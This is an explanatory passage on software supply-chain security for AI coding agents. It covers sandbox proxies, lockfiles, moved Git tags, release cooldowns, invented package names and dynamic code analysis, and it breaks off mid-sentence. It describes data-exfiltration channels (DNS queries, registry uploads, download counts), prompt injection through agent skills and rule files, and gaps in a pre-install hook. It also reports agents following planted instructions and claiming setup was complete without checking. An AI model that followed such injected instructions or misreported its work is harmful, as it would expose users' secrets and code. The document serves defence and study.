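Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct network access and sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which permits listed domains and asks the user about new ones. When the version that runs on Anthropic's servers launched in 2025, its default list of permitted domains included the main package registries. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the proxy decides by domain without inspecting the traffic, and that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out.

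A registry has the same problem because it accepts uploads as well as serving downloads. Publishing a package on npm sends the archive to `registry.npmjs.org`, the same server people install from. A malicious script can put stolen keys into a package and publish it there with an access token that the attacker included in the script, so removing the user's npm token from the environment doesn't prevent this. The attackers who compromised Nx similarly had their script upload stolen data to GitHub.

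PyPI takes uploads at a separate address, `upload.pypi.org`, so an allowlist that contains only the download addresses blocks publishing there. npm uses the same server for downloads and uploads, so the filter has to tell reading from writing. That information is encrypted, so a proxy that sees only the domain can't do this. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can block uploads, but this also breaks some legitimate functions such as `npm audit`, which sends the registry a list of installed packages to check for known flaws.

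Even a filter that permits only downloads leaves a narrow channel for leaking data. npm publishes download counts, so an attacker could register two packages for each bit of a key and later check which of each pair the script had downloaded. A 128-bit key would take 256 packages. The channel is slow and noisy, and the registry's operators might notice it, but the filter wouldn't block it because each request is a permitted download.

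The `torchtriton` program sent its data out through the domain name system, the service that turns names such as `pypi.org` into network addresses. It encrypted the stolen files and put them into the names it looked up, and a server under the attacker's control received the queries. A filter that checks only web traffic doesn't block this, but a sandbox whose only route out is a proxy does, if the proxy checks its list of allowed names before looking a name up.

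A harness can avoid depending on the filter by keeping secrets and network access apart. It can install packages in a container that can reach the registries but holds no credentials or private source code, then copy the result to a second container that has the project's files but no network access. A malicious package may still run in either container, but the first holds little worth stealing. In the second, the package can damage the project's files but can't send them out.

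## What do version pins, lockfiles and hashes guarantee?

Keeping secrets away from the network limits the damage a malicious package can do. Pins and lockfiles work earlier, by making an install fetch the same packages today as when somebody last checked them. A pin is a requirement for one exact version or one exact hash. Developers use the word loosely for three guarantees of different strength:

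- the same version number;
- the same bytes for a package that the project names;
- the same bytes for every package that the install brings in.

A line such as `requests==2.31.0` in a Python requirements file guarantees only the version number. A PyPI release can contain several files, and the project's owner, or someone who had stolen the owner's token, used to be able to add files to a release that was years old. If the release had no wheel for the user's machine, pip would then have installed a newly added compatible wheel instead of the old source archive. On 22 July 2026, according to Robert, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than fourteen days old. The line also doesn't fix the versions of the dependencies of `requests`, which the package specifies as ranges.

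### What an installer checks

npm's lockfile, `package-lock.json`, has an entry for each package in the project. Here is one for an invented package, with the hash shortened:

```
"node_modules/tide-tables": {
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.org/tide-tables/-/tide-tables-2.3.1.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-9fK2...",
  "hasInstallScript": true
}
```

npm's *package-lock.json* documents the fields. `resolved` is the address where npm found the archive. If that address is on npm's public registry, npm substitutes whichever registry the user has configured, so the same lockfile works behind a company proxy. `integrity` is the archive's hash. npm computes the hash of each archive it downloads and stops with an error if the two differ. The last field marks packages that have install scripts.

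The lockfile takes priority over the manifest's ranges. In an example from Copes's *The package-lock.json guide*, the manifest accepts `fastify` `^5.6.0`, but npm keeps installing the 5.6.0 recorded in the lockfile after newer releases come out.

`npm install` follows the lockfile as long as it agrees with the manifest. If an edit to the manifest has made them disagree, it chooses new versions where needed and rewrites the lockfile. `npm ci` never changes either file. According to npm, it exits with an error if the lockfile is missing or disagrees with the manifest, and it deletes `node_modules` before installing.

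That deletion has a security benefit. To save time, `npm install` can rely on a hidden lockfile inside `node_modules` instead of rereading the installed packages, and it uses the folders' dates to judge whether that record is current. Editing a file deep inside a package may not change the folder's date, so tampering with installed packages can survive `npm install`, but not `npm ci`.

An agent can accidentally undo a lockfile's protection. If `npm ci` fails because `package.json` and the lockfile disagree, running `npm install` usually clears the error by updating the lockfile to versions nobody has reviewed. A harness that relies on a lockfile should therefore treat any change to it as a code change.

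Python's pip has a hash-checking mode, which starts when the user passes `--require-hashes` or when any line in the requirements file includes a hash. pip then requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies, and stops if one is missing. It doesn't check the hashes of build tools it fetches to build a package from source, so users should also pass `--only-binary :all:`.

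Python's packaging tools long had separate lockfile formats. PEP 751, a standard accepted in 2025, defines a shared one called `pylock.toml`. It lists the files available for each package and requires a hash for every archive, so an installer can pick the files that suit the machine without choosing versions again.

Go also checks that each user gets the same file as everyone else. Each project stores hashes in a file called `go.sum`, but the first time somebody downloads a version there is no stored hash to compare, so Go consults the checksum database. This public log, run by Google, keeps the first hash it saw for each version and never replaces it, so even a package's author can't change a published version unnoticed. In 2025 the maintainers of go-containerregistry deleted version 0.20.4 and recreated it with extra commits. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues,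 2026) reports that users then got a checksum error, and the project had to publish 0.20.5. The log proves only that everyone gets the same file. The malicious imitation of BoltDB would have passed, because the log keeps whatever came first.

| Mechanism | Same version | Same bytes | Covers transitive packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version in a manifest | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| `npm install` with a lockfile | Yes, until the manifest or command requires a change | Yes, for archives it downloads | Yes |
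| `npm ci` | Yes, or it stops | Yes | Yes |
| pip's hash-checking mode | Yes, or it stops | Yes, except for build tools | Yes |
| `pylock.toml` | Yes | Yes, for archives | Yes |
| Go with `go.sum` and the checksum database | Yes | Yes, and the same as other users get | Yes |

### Why a tag is not a pin

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running a project's tests and releases on build servers, lets a project reuse steps, called actions, that other people have written. A workflow (the file that lists the steps) names an action with a reference like `tj-actions/changed-files@v39`. The part after the `@` is a Git tag, a label that points to one commit, or saved state of the code. Anyone who controls the repository can move the tag to another commit, even though it looks like a version pin.

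On 14 March 2025, somebody moved the tags of `changed-files`, an action that lists the files a proposed change affects. Mark Esler told the oss-security mailing list that all 361 tags pointed to one malicious commit. Its title, "chore(deps): lock file maintenance", resembled those that update bots give to routine changes. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), over 23,000 repositories used the action. The malicious code downloaded a Python script that searched the build server's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anybody can read if the repository is public.

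According to CISA's alert on the incident (2025), the attackers may have got in through another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, which had been compromised three days earlier.

Tags that had long been stable weren't safe. Of the 346 tags that moved in the copy of the repository Rapaport and colleagues examined, 340 had stayed in place for at least 148 days. Workflows that named an action by its full commit hash kept running the old code, because Git computes the hash from the commit itself. GitHub recommends this form as the only reference that can't change, according to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), and organisations can require it. But *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% of 382 workflows pinned at least one action by hash.

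A year later, an attacker used the same trick on the action for the Trivy scanner. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, the attacker moved 76 of the action's 77 version tags on 19 March 2026. The exposure lasted about 12 hours. LiteLLM's developers believe their own attackers got in through Trivy.

Most tag moves are probably not attacks, since maintainers also move tags to correct a release. But in the public repositories that Rapaport and colleagues studied, 68% of the 626,008 moves between 2016 and 2025 changed the files that users receive. GitHub has offered releases with fixed tags since August 2025, but each project has to turn the feature on.

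If a hash is recorded, a change to the source causes an error instead of going unnoticed. Many build recipes in Nixpkgs, a large package collection, identify the source by tag but also store its expected hash. When Rapaport and colleagues rebuilt affected packages without the collection's stored copies, three failed because the source no longer matched the recorded hash.

### What a perfect lockfile leaves open

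A lockfile records what the registry served when the lockfile was created, even if that was malicious. A developer who set up a new project with axios at 01:00 UTC on 31 March 2026 could have received the malicious version 1.14.1 and a lockfile with its correct hash. Every later `npm ci` would have accepted that version until npm removed it. Signed attestations are meant to record who built a file and from what source, which a hash doesn't show.

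Locked code can download more code when it runs, and lockfiles don't cover those downloads. The malicious `changed-files` commit had a fixed hash, but it ran a script from another address. A hash could have fixed every byte of Cline 2.3.0, but the package's install script requested `openclaw@latest` from npm. Cutting off network access after the locked packages are downloaded prevents this, provided install scripts don't run during the download.

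An attacker can also change the lockfile itself, for example by submitting a useful bug fix that includes an edited lockfile. One entry keeps its package name and version, but its `resolved` field now contains the URL of the attacker's archive and its `integrity` field contains that archive's hash, so the hash check passes. To catch this, a reviewer has to notice two changed lines in a file that may have thousands, and GitHub collapses such files by default.

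npm 12's default block on archives from other servers makes the attack harder, but the attacker can still direct the entry to a different package on the same registry, or to an older version with a known flaw. A build server can check for a swapped archive by asking the registry which hash it lists for each name and version, then comparing. An agent working on a freshly cloned project needs such a check most, because a stranger wrote the lockfile.

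### What pinning does to a dependency graph

Many projects pin only their direct dependencies, by writing exact versions in the manifest, which seems to give the same protection with less effort. He et al. tested this approach on their 20,000 sampled packages and GitHub projects.

They copied each manifest as it stood in September 2022 and pinned every direct dependency in the copy to an exact version. They then used an undocumented npm option that ignores releases after a given date to work out what each manifest would have installed on five dates over the next 12 months. The pins stayed unchanged throughout the simulation.

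They measured exposure by counting floating dependencies, the links in a dependency graph that accept a range of versions and would therefore let in a malicious update automatically. If *n* is the number of packages in the graph, their statistical model estimates that pinning changes the logarithm of this count (plus one) by:

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

In a dependency graph of 50 packages, pinning cuts the number of floating dependencies by about 17%, which reduces exposure. The benefit shrinks as the graph grows and disappears at 498 packages, by the paper's estimate. At 2,000 packages, pinning increases the number of floating dependencies by about 13%. Of the GitHub projects sampled, 26% had at least 498 packages.

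Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8.

Pinning can increase the number of floating dependencies because it can make npm install a second copy of a package. Suppose a project accepts `colour` 2.0.0 or later, and its charting library needs `colour` 2.3.0 or later. npm installs one copy that satisfies both, say 2.5.0. If the project pins `colour` to 2.0.0, that version is too old for the charting library, so npm installs 2.5.0 as well. Pinning `colour` and the charting library removes two floating dependencies, but if `colour` has three of its own, the second copy adds three, so the total rises by one.

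Counting links somewhat overstates the added risk. If the extra links lead to packages already in the graph, a malicious newest release would have reached the project anyway. The risk grows only if an older copy needs packages that aren't in the graph, or accepts an older version range in which an attacker can also publish. The effect also depends on npm being able to install several versions of the same package. He et al. expect pinning in most other ecosystems to bring a small benefit and no harm, but to cause more version conflicts.

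The finding doesn't apply to a full lockfile, which pins every dependency in the graph, including those that other authors specified as version ranges. He and colleagues recommend that applications commit a lockfile to their repository, and 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample had done so. Regenerating the lockfile applies the version ranges again.

A package's author can't pass such a lockfile on to the package's users. He and colleagues simulated what would happen if authors could. They assumed that an attacker compromises one of the 1,000 npm packages whose compromise would spread furthest. Without any defence, an average of 1.93% of all npm downloads would be affected. They then chose up to 100 important packages whose maintainers pin their dependencies, review every update and catch every malicious one:

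| Packages defended | Reduction if they pin direct dependencies | Reduction if they pin the whole graph for their users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

These figures are optimistic because no reviewer catches everything and the simulated maintainers finished their reviews instantly. Pinning the whole graph for users would need a change to npm. However, npm has since stopped using `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, a lockfile inside a package, and now advises authors to put copies of the dependencies in the package instead.

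### Waiting before installing a new release

A lockfile protects a project between updates, but each update can bring in a malicious release. He et al. observe that the choice between pins and ranges matters mainly if such releases go unnoticed for a long time. Attacks on popular packages now often last only hours, so several tools make users wait before installing a new release.

| Tool | Default wait | Notes |
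|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | Since April 2026 |
| Yarn, recent versions | 1 day | Users can turn it off |
| npm 11.10 and later | None | Optional setting, in days, since February 2026 |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Since July 2026; security fixes don't wait |

Robert gives the dates for pnpm and npm, and JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* lists the default for Yarn. Robert thinks an optional wait is the same as no wait for most projects. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) covers the default for Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates.

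An update bot's waiting period doesn't apply when a developer or agent runs `npm install` directly, so package managers need the setting too. *Minimum release age*, a documentation page for Renovate, another update bot, describes passing npm a cut-off date when the bot regenerates a lockfile, which extends the wait to transitive dependencies. A project's `.npmrc` overrides the user's, so a cloned project could set npm's wait to zero. A harness can prevent this by passing the setting on the command line, which overrides both.

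Before Dependabot had a default delay for updates, few projects chose to set one. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a delay configured in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April 2026. A repository can configure each package ecosystem, such as npm or pip, separately. Of the 244 ecosystem configurations with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days. Tools that recommend a delay may have influenced that choice, since 43 of the repositories added one after a security checker flagged its absence. Tanaka and colleagues don't claim that seven days is the best choice.

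GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports a three-day wait after a release with a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a wait could have filtered out. Even a 24-hour wait would have avoided the malicious releases of LiteLLM (available for 40 minutes), arrayref (86 minutes), axios (three hours) and Cline (eight hours). But 34 days passed between the release of xz 5.6.0 and Freund's report, and `indexed-btree` was available for months. A wait also doesn't protect against a package that an attacker registered long ago under a misleading name.

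### One malicious release and one urgent fix

Suppose a build server installs the newest versions once a day at a random time, and a malicious release stays available for three hours. The chance of installing it is 3/24, or one in eight, but falls to zero if the server only installs releases that are at least a day old.

Now suppose that an urgent fix also comes out for a flaw in the version the project already uses. Attackers exploit each unpatched project with probability *h* per day. A wait of *w* days adds roughly w × h to the chance of an attack. If the two attacks would do equal damage, waiting pays off when:

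w × h < 1/8

A one-day wait is worthwhile if *h* is below 12.5% a day, and a seven-day wait if it is below about 1.8%. In this example the six extra days only delay urgent fixes, because the malicious release is gone within a day. A seven-day wait would help against a release that takes several days to detect. If urgent fixes were ten times as common as malicious releases, both thresholds would be ten times lower.

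Waiting is more worthwhile when installs are frequent. An agent that sets up a fresh environment every hour is certain to install something during a three-hour attack, so the right-hand side becomes 1 instead of 1/8. A seven-day wait is then worthwhile unless *h* exceeds about 14% a day. A system called YUL always enforces the newest release, which gives up this protection in exchange for faster fixes.

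Exempting urgent fixes avoids much of the harm of delaying updates, which is why Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. Other exemptions are riskier. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, a few projects exempted packages by name, including security-critical ones such as cryptographic libraries. Those libraries would also be valuable targets for attackers, and Robert warns that exemptions remove the protection where it mattered.

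### Does somebody else have to install it first?

Critics object that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and discover the attack. If everyone waited three days, they argue, nobody would notice the attack until everyone had installed the malware at the same time.

Malicious releases can be detected without victims, though, because security companies' scanners can download and examine a new release as soon as it appears, and maintainers can notice a release they didn't make. GitHub justifies its default by saying it gives these groups time to catch them. The axios attack is consistent with that reasoning, since outside observers detected it within about 40 minutes.

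Other cases support the critics. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a machine, and Freund found the xz backdoor while using an affected system. The security company StepSecurity detected the `changed-files` attack from an unexpected network connection that the action made when it ran. If everyone waited, detection would therefore suffer little where scanners can recognise malicious code by reading it, and more where the code can be detected only in use. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the usual wait is over, which would evade scanners that only run a release and watch it. For now, some users will still install early, if only because npm has no wait by default.

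## How well do AI coding agents check what they install?

Pins, hashes and waiting periods protect a project only if somebody chose the right packages. An agent that sets up a cloned project chooses them based on the project's files. Bagmar and Saraf tested how well agents check those files. Each test project was a small Python program with working code and one planted trap, and the setup request contained no hint about security.

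There were twelve scenarios, one of them in two variants. Nearly all the traps were in documentation or setup files, such as the README, `requirements.txt` or a Makefile. An attacker could plant them with a pull request that changes no program code.

The nine pairings of harness and model covered four harnesses. Claude Code ran with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GitHub's Copilot CLI with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor selected its model automatically. Each pairing ran 10 times on most scenarios and 30 times on each of the five scenarios that used ten different packages.

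Fixed rules scored each run by what ended up installed, in which version and from which index. An agent caught the trap only if it avoided or flagged it before installing. The planted misspellings didn't exist on PyPI, so there the rules counted an attempt to install one as a failure, since a real attacker would have registered the name. Adding up the nine pairings gives these results:

| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
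|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README (`tranformers`) | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 |
| Different separator (`azurecore` for `azure-core`) | 217 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 |
| README and manifest disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| 377 misspelt names in one file | 44 of 90 |
| Dependency confusion through an extra index | 55 of 90 |
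| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 |
| The same registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| Extra index hidden in `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 |
| Makefile that redirects pip to another index | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 |

Agents recognise wrong names far better than wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect, but didn't test, that this comes from the training data, because security advisories often list misspelt package names, while `--extra-index-url` is a routine option that appears in over 5,500 README files on GitHub. The wrong names that agents miss most often are those with the wrong separators. Cursor installed such a name in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 never did.

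Agents also treat instructions differently depending on where they find them. Every pairing refused to install a package recommended in an error message, but most followed the same kind of instruction in a README or a requirements file.

### One model in two harnesses

When the registry was at a local address, Opus 4.8 caught it in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, with identical files. When the registry was at a public web address, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

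Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference between harnesses to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command and to a system prompt in Copilot CLI that makes the model wary of unfamiliar domains. The swaps show that the harness matters, but not which feature made the difference, because harnesses differ in many ways at once. The tests also ran without a person at the keyboard, so nobody used the pause to reject a command.

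In the transcript of a successful check, Opus downloaded the package from the suspicious registry without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the package searched for environment variables with names containing KEY, TOKEN or SECRET and sent them to a server, so Opus refused to continue. In a failed run, Sonnet never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete.

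These results date from June 2026, and newer models have come out since. Bagmar and Saraf did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes as recent releases. They also had no human comparison group, so their figures don't show whether agents check packages less carefully than developers do.

### Warnings after the install

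Agents tried to install a package by the wrong name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they noticed and reported the mistake afterwards. Bagmar and Saraf still count these runs as failures because a malicious package's install code would already have run.

A late warning is more useful when the package is vulnerable rather than malicious. The flaw does no harm until an attacker exploits it, so the developer can still upgrade. After installing the package, Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In the other seven pairings of model and tool, the agent never mentioned a flaw, although the models can describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly.

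Whether the user hears about a flaw also depends on the package manager. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable versions with pip, Cargo and npm. Pip and Cargo print no advisories, and neither model mentioned any of the flaws when using them. npm prints advisories after installing. Opus told the user about all 20 and GPT-5.5 about only one.

The tests ran before npm 12 came out, whose block on install scripts can leave time for a late warning to help.

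Asking an agent to be careful helps only against the danger the request names. Bagmar and Saraf gave the three Codex models increasingly specific instructions to verify package names and sources. Detection of the hidden index rose from 0% to 93%, but the models still installed a vulnerable version every time. An instruction to check versions against known flaws raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals to install a vulnerable version from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

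### A check that runs before the install

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python, that examines each `pip install` command before the shell runs it. It blocks the command if any of seven tests fails:

1. The name is one typing error, or one separator, away from that of a popular package.
2. The name doesn't exist on PyPI.
3. The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
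4. The command uses an index outside a short trusted list.
5. A requirements file in the command contains an index address or a vulnerable version.
6. The command points pip to a different settings file.
7. The requested version has a known vulnerability, and a fixed version exists.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant to cover. It missed the one in which an error message recommended `data-utils`, a real PyPI package unrelated to the project. A registry lookup can't show that a package is unrelated, but the models found that neither the README nor the manifest mentioned it.

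Bagmar and Saraf estimated false alarms by running the name and source tests on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The hook flagged five (0.5%), including `tomli`, which is one letter away from `toml`. Less popular packages might cause more false alarms, and the estimate excludes the age and vulnerability tests.

They acknowledge that they built the hook to catch these same scenarios, so the score doesn't predict how well the hook would do against new attacks. An attacker who knew the rules could also write the README to get around them. The hook reads only the `pip install` command and the requirements files named in that command. It doesn't cover `uv sync`, which installs whatever the project's manifest lists, or the build programs that pip runs for source packages.

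The published pseudocode suggests two more gaps. The hook lets through every command that isn't a pip install, so an agent that follows the README in the Makefile scenario and runs `make setup` would apparently get past it. The hook also accepts any index whose address contains a trusted name, so `pypi.org.attacker.example` would pass. Comparing the exact host name would fix the second gap. The first is harder to fix because the install command is itself second-order code, run by the Makefile.

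### Names that models invent

Registering a package name that language models invent, and waiting for people or agents to install it, is called slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and extracted the packages named in the answers. In November he looked up the doubtful names on PyPI and npm, and used creation dates to check which packages existed when the model named them. He didn't count correct imports as nonexistent packages when the module and package names differ, as with `yaml` and PyYAML.

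Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of each model's package mentions were of packages that don't exist. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. There were 104 invented names that all five models produced, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one. Attackers can't register all 104, because four are in an npm scope where only the owner can publish, and PyPI prohibits some names.

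Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 (about 1%) had been registered roughly six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered them to keep attackers out. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

His list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November, which let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the 104 names on the final list was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, which is nearly the same rate. With so few names, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

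The rates come from models answering questions, not from agents that can search a registry or react to a failed install. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's control tests, a project imported Celery, a well-known task queue, but its documentation didn't name the package. All seven models worked out the right name, though an obscure library would have been a harder test.

Djire (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that giving a model information from a registry lowered the rate of invented package names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. A stricter method can bring the rate to zero, because a registry holds a finite list of names and a program can always check whether a name is on it.

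*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies that test while the model is writing. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each from a set of candidates. After `pip install`, PackMonitor removes every candidate that could not lead to a listed name. Once the model has written `google-proto`, for example, it can only continue toward a listed name that begins that way. None of the five models tested invented a package name under this restriction, which added less than 0.6 seconds per answer on average.

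The guarantee covers only names that follow `pip install`, so a model can still write an invented name into `requirements.txt`. It also stops protecting against an invented name once an attacker registers it, because the name is then on the list.

### Instructions that steer the choice

Attackers can also make a model choose their package. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with malicious agent skills written to make models use `awesome_request` instead of `requests`. On one set of tasks, a skill that openly recommended the package succeeded in 7% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. An automated search for more persuasive wording raised this range to 35% to 100%.

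Scanners gave little protection. Two of three pattern-based scanners found nothing wrong with the skills, and the third rated them low risk. One of four language-model scanners flagged them, as did a service that runs skills in a sandbox. After the researchers revised a skill in response to the warnings, the language-model scanner no longer flagged it and the sandbox service lowered its rating to suspicious.

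The study tested only small open models, and it counted package names in generated code, not installs. The attack's success rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or heavily disguised it, but the attack still worked when they split the name into pieces. Reviewers therefore have reason to look closely at every package a skill names.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents. Rule files such as `CLAUDE.md` describe a project's conventions to an agent, and developers often copy them from public collections. The researchers added instructions to these files telling the agent to replace a popular package with an imitation, such as `numpy_hl` for `numpy`, and hosted the imitations on a private copy of PyPI.

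Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the imitation in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package, and Cursor did so in up to 98%. In 33 of the 87 `numpy` tasks, Claude Code wrote the malicious import but went back to `numpy` when it failed because the package wasn't installed. In three others, it recognised the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

More capable models were easier to steer when the harness stayed the same. Wang and colleagues think this is because these models follow instructions more faithfully. If so, better models alone won't solve the problem. Attacks succeeded less often on tasks in large existing projects, at an average rate of 19%. None of five detectors reliably identified the altered files. The one that caught the most missed 20% of them and flagged 34% of harmless files.

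### Versions from memory

Agents can choose a bad version even when no attacker is involved. An agent may write a version into a manifest because it was current when the model's training data ended. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks across six package ecosystems and ran each task three times per agent. The tasks asked for a feature and didn't mention packages. Among runs that used the expected package, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

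The agents got Python and npm versions right every time, mostly by using commands that fetch the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, and all 60 runs there used outdated versions. For example, both agents wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1.

YUL is a hook that intercepts an agent's install commands and manifest edits and looks up each package in the package's registry. If a package doesn't exist, or the declared version rules out the newest release, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to fix. With YUL, agents got the newest release in 93% of the outdated Opus runs and 96% of the outdated DeepSeek runs.

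Five runs failed for different reasons. Two Opus runs declared a version in a part of Cargo's manifest that YUL doesn't read, and one kept an older version for compatibility. In two runs, DeepSeek took YUL's message for a planted instruction, and in one of them it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus expressed no such doubts. Claude Code tells its model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, while OpenCode returns them as an ordinary tool error.

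While the malicious axios release was on npm, however, YUL's rule would have pushed agents towards it.

### What a check can decide

Prompting a model to check packages makes it more likely to do so, but a hook checks them every time. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist, and not to look it up in the registry. Claude Code obeyed, but the YUL hook blocked its edit to the manifest. Text that misleads the model doesn't affect the hook's lookup.

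This works for questions that a program can answer by looking something up, such as whether a name exists, whether an address is on the trusted list, whether a version is the newest, or whether a database lists a flaw in it. The answers are only as accurate as the lists, and the program has to find every package first. A manifest written as a Python program, such as `setup.py`, can build its package list as it runs, so YUL cannot read all such manifests.

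Other questions, such as what the user wanted or whether a package is harmful, can't be answered from a list. A model can judge better than a lookup whether the user wanted `data-utils`, because that depends on the task. A malicious package with an original name, a few months on PyPI and no entry in a vulnerability database would pass all seven of Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a production version of their hook check the full set of packages an install would bring in, not the text of the command. A harness could have the package manager write a lockfile without installing anything. It would then test every entry, including transitive dependencies that neither the command nor the manifest names, and install only from that lockfile.

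## What can an analysis say about code that a program generates as it runs?

A lockfile lists every package that an install will bring in, but a harness can't use it to identify all the code that will run, because a program can build and execute new code while it runs. Programmers call this dynamic evaluation. In JavaScript and Python, the function `eval` runs text as code, and Python's `exec` does the same for longer texts. Reflection lets a program look up a function or class by a name held in a string and then use it. A program can also write a new file and import it or start it as a separate process.

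### A function named in a file

This Python program reads a settings file and calls the function named there:

```
import importlib, json

with open("task.json") as f:
    task = json.load(f)

module = importlib.import_module(task["module"])
function = getattr(module, task["function"])
function(task["argument"])
```

If `task.json` names the module `reports`, the function `summarise` and the argument `may.csv`, the program summarises the figures for May. Editing the file to name Python's standard module `shutil`, its function `rmtree` and the argument `archive` makes the same program delete the folder `archive`.

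Many analysers start by building a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and follow it to find everything the program might do. The last line here could call any function in any module on the machine, so a complete graph would need an arrow from that line to all of them. Java has the same problem with `Class.forName`, which finds a class by its name. Yannis Smaragdakis, a program analysis researcher at the University of Athens, says in a set of slides that assuming the method can return every possible class is too imprecise.

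Agents create the same situation when they write scripts that write scripts. An agent asked to check some sales figures might produce this one, called `make_checks.py`:

```
import csv, subprocess

with open("rules.csv") as rules, open("check.py", "w") as out:
    out.write("from sales import *\n")
    for column, test in csv.reader(rules):
        out.write(f"assert {column} {test}\n")

subprocess.run(["python", "check.py"])
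```

The script `make_checks.py` turns each row of `rules.csv` into an assertion in `check.py`, so a row containing `total` and `> 0` becomes `assert total > 0`. A reviewer who approves the script can work out what `check.py` will contain if `rules.csv` is already on disk and nobody changes it first, but not if the script downloads the table. A row can also contain a call to another function, which then runs as part of a command the reviewer has already approved.

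### Ignoring the code or assuming the worst

Most analysers leave some of this code out. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits and nine other researchers wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs made unsound choices on purpose. A typical tool allows for everything that ordinary language features could do, but treats a few awkward features as if they had no effect. For example, it may assume that `eval` does nothing unless the tool can determine the text in advance. Livshits and his colleagues call such tools "soundy" and want their makers to state clearly which features the tools skip.

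They defend the practice by arguing that modelling every feature soundly usually makes the results too vague to use, and often too large to compute. They add that many uses, including security analysis, can tolerate gaps. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for honest programmers' mistakes, since finding half of them is still useful. It is a poor argument when the program's author is hostile and can put the harmful part in code the tool doesn't analyse.

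*Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* (2018) describes string splitting as one of the most common ways to disguise JavaScript malware. The program stores a command as harmless-looking fragments, joins them as it runs, and passes the result to `eval`. In the paper's example, the command opens a shell through Internet Explorer, and the analysers available at the time could not determine anything about the joined text. Free tools that disguise JavaScript code are easy to find, according to *Fakeium* (2024).

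Running a program can reveal some of what an analyser missed. *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of Python projects with working test suites, recorded which functions called which during the tests and found gaps in the call graphs that static tools produced. TamiFlex, a tool described in *SEA* (2017), fills such gaps by replacing each dynamic call with the code that ran in recorded runs. But a recording covers only what happened in those runs. A recording of the `ordered-btree` package would have looked clean because its payload waited for a particular value.

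A tool can instead assume that evaluated code may do anything. This is sound, but it leads to the same uninformative report as for an install command. *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction* (2021) reports that analysers commonly stop with an error at an `eval` they can't resolve, or forbid it. *JSAI* (2014), a JavaScript analyser, prints a warning if the program might call `eval`. None of the 28 real programs in its test set used `eval`, so the rule had no drawback there. Such a warning helps a reviewer because it marks the line after which the analysis no longer holds.

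### Working out the possible strings

An analyser can sometimes do better by determining which texts could reach `eval`. This example succeeds:

```
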